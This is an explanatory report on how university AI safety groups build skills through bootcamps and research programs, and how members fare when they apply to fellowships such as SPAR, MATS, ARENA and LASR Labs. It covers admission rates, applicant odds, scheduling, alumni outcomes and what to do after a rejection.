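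James Lester, OAISI's president, reported that participants surveyed at the end of the program gave ARBOx an average of 9.15 out of 10 for helping them develop technical skills. Of 19 people who answered a question about the length of the second bootcamp, 14 were happy with it and five wanted more time. Lester thinks much of the value comes from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people would struggle to get by studying the exercises alone. He also warned that such surveys can mislead, and said a six-month follow-up was under way.

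At least four ARBOx alumni went on to selective fellowships: two to LASR Labs, one to MATS and one to Anthropic's program. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former ARBOx teaching assistant who now works at MATS, treats this mainly as a selection effect and suspects that all four had a very good chance of getting in anyway. A member of ARENA's staff replied that finishing a structured course may make people better applicants. These four cases don't show which explanation is right, especially without the total number of alumni.

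Comparing ARBOx with Georgia Tech supports the OASIS vote for long, intense sessions, although ARBOx's results are survey scores and Georgia Tech's is the number of members who remained, which was two. ARBOx participants have teaching assistants beside them when their code fails, and they can fit the course into a vacation. One round took place between New Year and the start of Oxford's term.

MARS participants do research instead of taking a course. Each team starts its project with a week together, and participants and mentors have generally said this helps projects gain momentum. According to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*, earlier participants had published at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. A later call from the Hub also listed NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Neither source gives the number of papers or projects, so they don't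 show how often teams publish.

The table compares the two programs with Chicago's XLab fellowship. The ARBOx details come from OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), and the MARS details are from its summer 2025 round.

| Program | Time | Help with the work | Financial support | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOx | 2 weeks, full-time | Lectures and teaching assistants | Free; lunch, and housing for people from outside Oxford | People who know some Python, linear algebra and AI safety |
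| MARS | About 12 weeks, 8–15 or more hours a week | Weekly meetings with mentors and research managers | Participants unpaid; housing and travel support for the first week | Students and professionals |
| XLab fellowship | 10 weeks, full-time | A research manager and an expert adviser | $10,000, housing and meals | Students and early-career researchers who can work in the US |

### Graduate students, researchers and paid staff

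The more successful local efforts all had help from experienced people. Most of the reading group leaders at Harvard and MIT in 2022 were doctoral students. According to *AI Safety University Groups*, local AI safety researchers mentored Oxford's early summer projects. OAISI has since held weekly dinners where researchers in the city discuss new technical work, so students can meet possible supervisors without leaving Oxford.

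A group can have many graduate students and still produce little research. Georgia Tech's group accepted 55 master's and doctoral students into its technical intro fellowship in 2025–26, but its reading group for graduate students averaged about eight people and led to one research project. Matlin has probably done more for undergraduate research there by taking students onto projects he was already running.

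Paid mentors and staff also help by sharing the work with students. Cambridge AI Safety Hub offered MARS mentors $30 an hour. XLab has program staff who help fellows find advisers. MIT's group runs machine learning bootcamps with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a separate organization that was already hiring in 2022.

Local and outside programs sometimes depend on the same people. Claudio Mayrink Verdun mentors research projects for Harvard's group, teaches ARENA's course at MIT's group and mentors for SPAR. A group in Boston can ask a mentor like him to help in person, but a group elsewhere may be able to reach him only through SPAR.

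The programs in the table also select their participants, and OAISI says many more applicants meet its technical requirements than it has places for. Some of the programs' success therefore comes from selection, and nobody has measured how much. The programs also take people from other universities. MARS originally preferred people who could work in UK or European time zones, but in 2026 Cambridge AI Safety Hub invited computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana to apply and offered to fly successful applicants to Britain. MARS is now an outside program for Purdue students, as SPAR is.

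A small club cannot easily hire staff or create a community of researchers, but it could run an ARENA-style course full-time for a week or two during a vacation if it can find someone to help participants with their code. It could also ask one doctoral student to take two members onto an existing research project, which would need much less organizing than starting six new ones.

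## Can the outside programs take these students, and do they help them?

Outside programs reject most of the people who apply. A student group that refers ten members to SPAR can hope for about two places, and it will probably get none if it refers the same ten to MATS. Most people who complete these programs go on to work in AI safety, but it is unclear how many would have done so anyway.

### Admission figures

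| Program and round | Applicants | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, fall 2025 | Not given | 309 | 13–33%, depending on how many projects a person applied to |
| ARENA, January 2026 | About 370 | 34 | About 9% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 | About 5.5% |

LASR Labs gives no applicant numbers in its calls for the summer 2026 and winter 2027 rounds.

According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place on at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. People who apply to more projects are probably keener and better prepared, so a member can't expect to double their chances just by sending more applications. But mentors judge each application separately, so applying to several projects should help, as should choosing less popular ones. One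 project received 249 applications that round, and another received five.

yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, put SPAR's overall rate that fall at around 18%. Kairos reported 309 participants on 80 projects, so if the 18% is right, roughly 1,700 people applied. SPAR had grown to about 400 participants by spring 2026, but that doesn't mean it was easier to get in, because the number of applicants may have grown too.

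The MATS figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's selection process. It is almost certainly MATS's own work, because it uses five rounds of application data and mentors' evaluations of past fellows to make recommendations for the next round. In summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen applicants and score those who passed. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. About 120 received offers and about 63 more joined a waitlist. A group member who reaches this stage therefore has about a one in five chance of an offer.

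None of this shows how undergraduates do. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that current students make up a stable share of applicants, but gives no percentage. Its education data are also unreliable. The text describes a growing share of applicants at bachelor's level, but the table beside it shows a fall from 44% to 35% over five rounds. The percentages for summer 2026 add up to 75%, so about a quarter of applicants are missing from the breakdown.

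ARENA calls itself "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Most of the 29 participants in its January 2026 round were in their mid-twenties to early thirties, and only one was a current undergraduate, down from four in the previous round. For most undergraduates, ARENA's public exercises are therefore a more realistic option than its course in London.

### If ten members apply

If ten members apply to SPAR and each has a 20% chance of getting in, the acceptance rate for people who applied to three to five projects, then on average two will get in. The chance that nobody gets in is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

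If the same ten apply to MATS with a 5.5% chance each, the expected number of places is 0.55, and the chance that nobody gets in is about 57%.

Real members don't have equal chances. A doctoral student with publications is more likely to get into MATS than a first-year who has just finished an intro fellowship. If two of the ten SPAR applicants have a 60% chance each and the other eight have 10%, the expected number of acceptances is still two, and the chance that nobody gets in falls to about 7%. But eight of the ten applicants have only half the average chance.

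Their results aren't independent either. Members of the same club have often taken the same course and may lack the same skills, so they could all be rejected in a round with few suitable projects. They may also compete for a single place on a popular project. An organizer can reduce this competition by helping members choose different projects.

Applying also takes time. yeedrag spent nine hours applying to SPAR, including interviews, and 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on applications to particular mentors. People whom MATS rejects early spend much less. Applicants can reuse some of the work, because other fellowships ask similar questions and one, Astra, accepts MATS's coding score and references.

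### Fitting a program around a degree

| Program | Dates | Fit with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 16 February–16 May 2026 | Part-time and remote, so students can do it during term |
| MATS | 19 January–10 April 2027; 1 June–20 August 2027 | The winter round overlaps with term; the summer round fits most long vacations |
| LASR Labs | 20 July–16 October 2026; 11 January–9 April 2027 | The summer round runs into the autumn term, and the winter round overlaps with term |
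| ARENA | 5 January–6 February 2026; 25 May–26 June 2026 | The January round overlaps with term at many universities; the May round fits many American calendars better than British ones |

The dates come from Covarrubias and Topaz, from the winter and summer announcements by MATS and LASR Labs, and from ARENA.

Students usually can't do MATS part-time. The program expects 40 hours a week and reduces this to 20 only for exceptionally strong candidates with other major commitments. Undergraduates who do MATS in the summer may also have to take leave in September to accept a funded extension of six to twelve months. In recent rounds, about 80% of fellows who applied for an extension got one.

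MATS's application dates suit students better than LASR Labs' do. MATS opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December 2026, so someone who finishes an intro fellowship this term can apply over the winter vacation. LASR Labs set a 30 March deadline for its 2026 summer round and planned to send offers in May, by which time many students have had to accept another internship.

### What alumni results can show

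MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. LASR's wording could include people who have since left the field, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a similar outside estimate. Clay compiled 647 profiles of current participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that around 80% of alumni were still in the field. He made the estimate quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of AI safety work, and the dataset includes only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. He also estimated that about 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. An organizer worried about training people for capabilities research would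 need that number broken down by role.

The publication results are good but incomplete. Half of the papers from LASR Labs' spring 2025 round were accepted at NeurIPS, and it had three papers in the main NeurIPS conference that year. If those are the same papers, the acceptance rate is based on only about six teams. Kairos says SPAR research has appeared at NeurIPS and ICML, but doesn't say how many papers.

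ARENA measures skills instead. Its 29 participants rated their confidence in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, at 3.7 out of 10 before the January 2026 course and 7.0 afterwards. They guessed that learning all the material alone would have taken about nine weeks, instead of the course's four. That is plausible given how Georgia Tech's study groups ended, though people are poor judges of how long something they didn't do would have taken.

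None of these figures measures how much a program helped its participants, because selection may explain much of the result, as it may at ARBOx. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, and looks for research ability and evidence of interest in AI safety. Many of the people it accepts would probably have found work in the field anyway. If 70% would have, the 75% figure means that MATS raised the share by five percentage points, but if 30% would have, it means that MATS raised the share by 45.

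MATS could run a better test by comparing the lowest-ranked people who received offers with the people on its waitlist, counting how many in each group worked in AI safety two years later. The two groups should be similar at the start, so most of the difference would come from the program. Many people on the waitlist would find another fellowship, so the test would show how much better MATS is than a strong applicant's next option, which is close to what an organizer needs to know.

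Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones would be difficult in practice. MATS has no single admission line, because each mentor or team of mentors ranks its own applicants, and some people on the waitlist may later get a place. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, so MATS would need to combine several rounds. It would also need replies from people it had rejected. MATS already warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and attracts the more engaged and successful alumni. Clay leaves the programs' own effect open and says that several fellowship leaders want an answer.

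### After a rejection

A rejection is weak evidence that someone would make a poor researcher. Applicants' scores on MATS's coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. All the application data together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. These relationships are weak partly because only the people MATS admitted have ratings, which hides any difference between them and much weaker applicants. Even so, luck and fit with a mentor probably matter a lot among applicants near the admission cutoff.

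yeedrag's applications illustrate this. yeedrag had a first-author conference paper and got full marks on MATS's coding test, but received no offer from MATS. Astra and ERA, two other competitive fellowships, both made offers. SPAR first sent a rejection from every project. Two mentors then got in touch, surprised that yeedrag wasn't on the list, and Kairos found a place.

A serious objection to referral is that a less experienced student may have no Astra offer to fall back on. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from more than 20 organizations. Almost all of them told applicants to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact. BlueDot is not much of a next step for a student who has just spent a term on a course adapted from its own. The author argues that programs should distinguish between applicants who nearly got in, those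 who need more training and those who applied for the wrong kind of work.

Some programs do more for applicants. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one person who reached the last stage received long comments on their work test, although a language model wrote much of the feedback. MARS followed up about a month later with more advice. SPAR has a separate letter for applicants in the top 10%. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates after many attempts. Returning applicants do better than new ones, but MATS can't yet tell whether they have improved or whether stronger candidates are more likely to reapply.

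Some people who teach newcomers now tell students who can't get into other programs to join SPAR or a similar part-time program before trying to write a paper alone. Most papers at large machine learning conferences have several authors. Three juniors who each work 15 to 20 hours a week for four months, with a supervisor, do about as much work as one person does in six months full-time. A beginner working alone also has to choose a question that is important and solvable, which is one of the hardest parts of research. A mentor can point out in the first week that someone has already tried the idea, and teammates who expect results at the next meeting make it harder to give up.

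This is good advice for anyone with an offer from SPAR, but it is less useful to the majority of applicants, who don't get one. The same people suggest that those applicants replicate published papers, work through ARENA's exercises and do projects of no more than a week or two. SPAR gives similar advice to technical applicants, and tells policy applicants to build up writing samples, for example by choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper.

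A student group can help most at this point. An organizer can read the rejected application, suggest projects that match the student's skills and find someone to comment on a replication. Joining a doctoral student's existing project may be better, and could also lead to a reference. MATS found that references from people at AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with selection than other types of reference, so a member who knows nobody in the field starts at a disadvantage.

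### Students who don't apply

Referral also depends on members wanting a career in AI safety, and many don't. The University of British Columbia group accepted 32 people into its first technical intro course and asked them whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Twenty-two answered after the first session and 16 after the last, and the answers had not changed much. Josh, one of the group's founders, had expected strong arguments about the risks to change many students' plans.

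The survey is small, and because it was anonymous, nobody can tell whether the same people answered twice. Lucy and Josh also know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and think the group influenced at least some of them. That is a good result for a new club, but they had not heard of any members getting into a fellowship through their training. A couple had said they were interested in applying.

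They had tried to prepare people with a seven-week course based on ARENA's material. Fifteen students took it, helped by a doctoral student who had been through MATS. Few dropped out, perhaps because the group provided dinner, but the students met for only four hours a week and got halfway through the introductory chapter. Two attempts at short research projects did worse. Nobody completed a project during the first, and only two people came to the second, which had no mentors and took place the week before final exams. Better timing would probably have helped. Lucy and Josh also suggest making a project compulsory in the course and telling applicants so in advance.

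### Other careers and other topics

Some field-builders object that the system favors researchers. AI safety organizations also need managers, policy staff, communicators and founders, but most of the selective programs choose people for research ability. A student who would be excellent at running an organization may be rejected by these programs and conclude that they can't contribute to the field. Some people who hire for these organizations reply that they can teach a technical person to manage, but can't easily teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set research priorities. That is reasonable for jobs leading a research team, but has little bearing on jobs in journalism, event organizing or government.

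MATS now has a track for founding and field-building. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists options outside the four programs, such as Tarbell for journalism and Horizon for placements in Washington. An organizer who refers everyone to MATS and SPAR out of habit will miss these other options.

Mentors also decide what newcomers learn to work on. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorts the projects offered by MATS, SPAR and two other fellowships by theme. Garg regards each project as a senior researcher's bet on what matters. If many mentors make the same bet, much of the next generation will learn the same methods, and a student with a different idea may not find a supervisor.

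Beginners usually gain from working on a question that someone more experienced chose. Programs differ in how much choice they allow. Some MATS mentors assign a direction, while others propose several projects and let fellows suggest their own. At LASR Labs, people must accept a place before they know which projects will be available, which yeedrag disliked. Organizers can ask members what they want to study before showing them a list of projects, and can use reading groups to cover subjects that few mentors offer.
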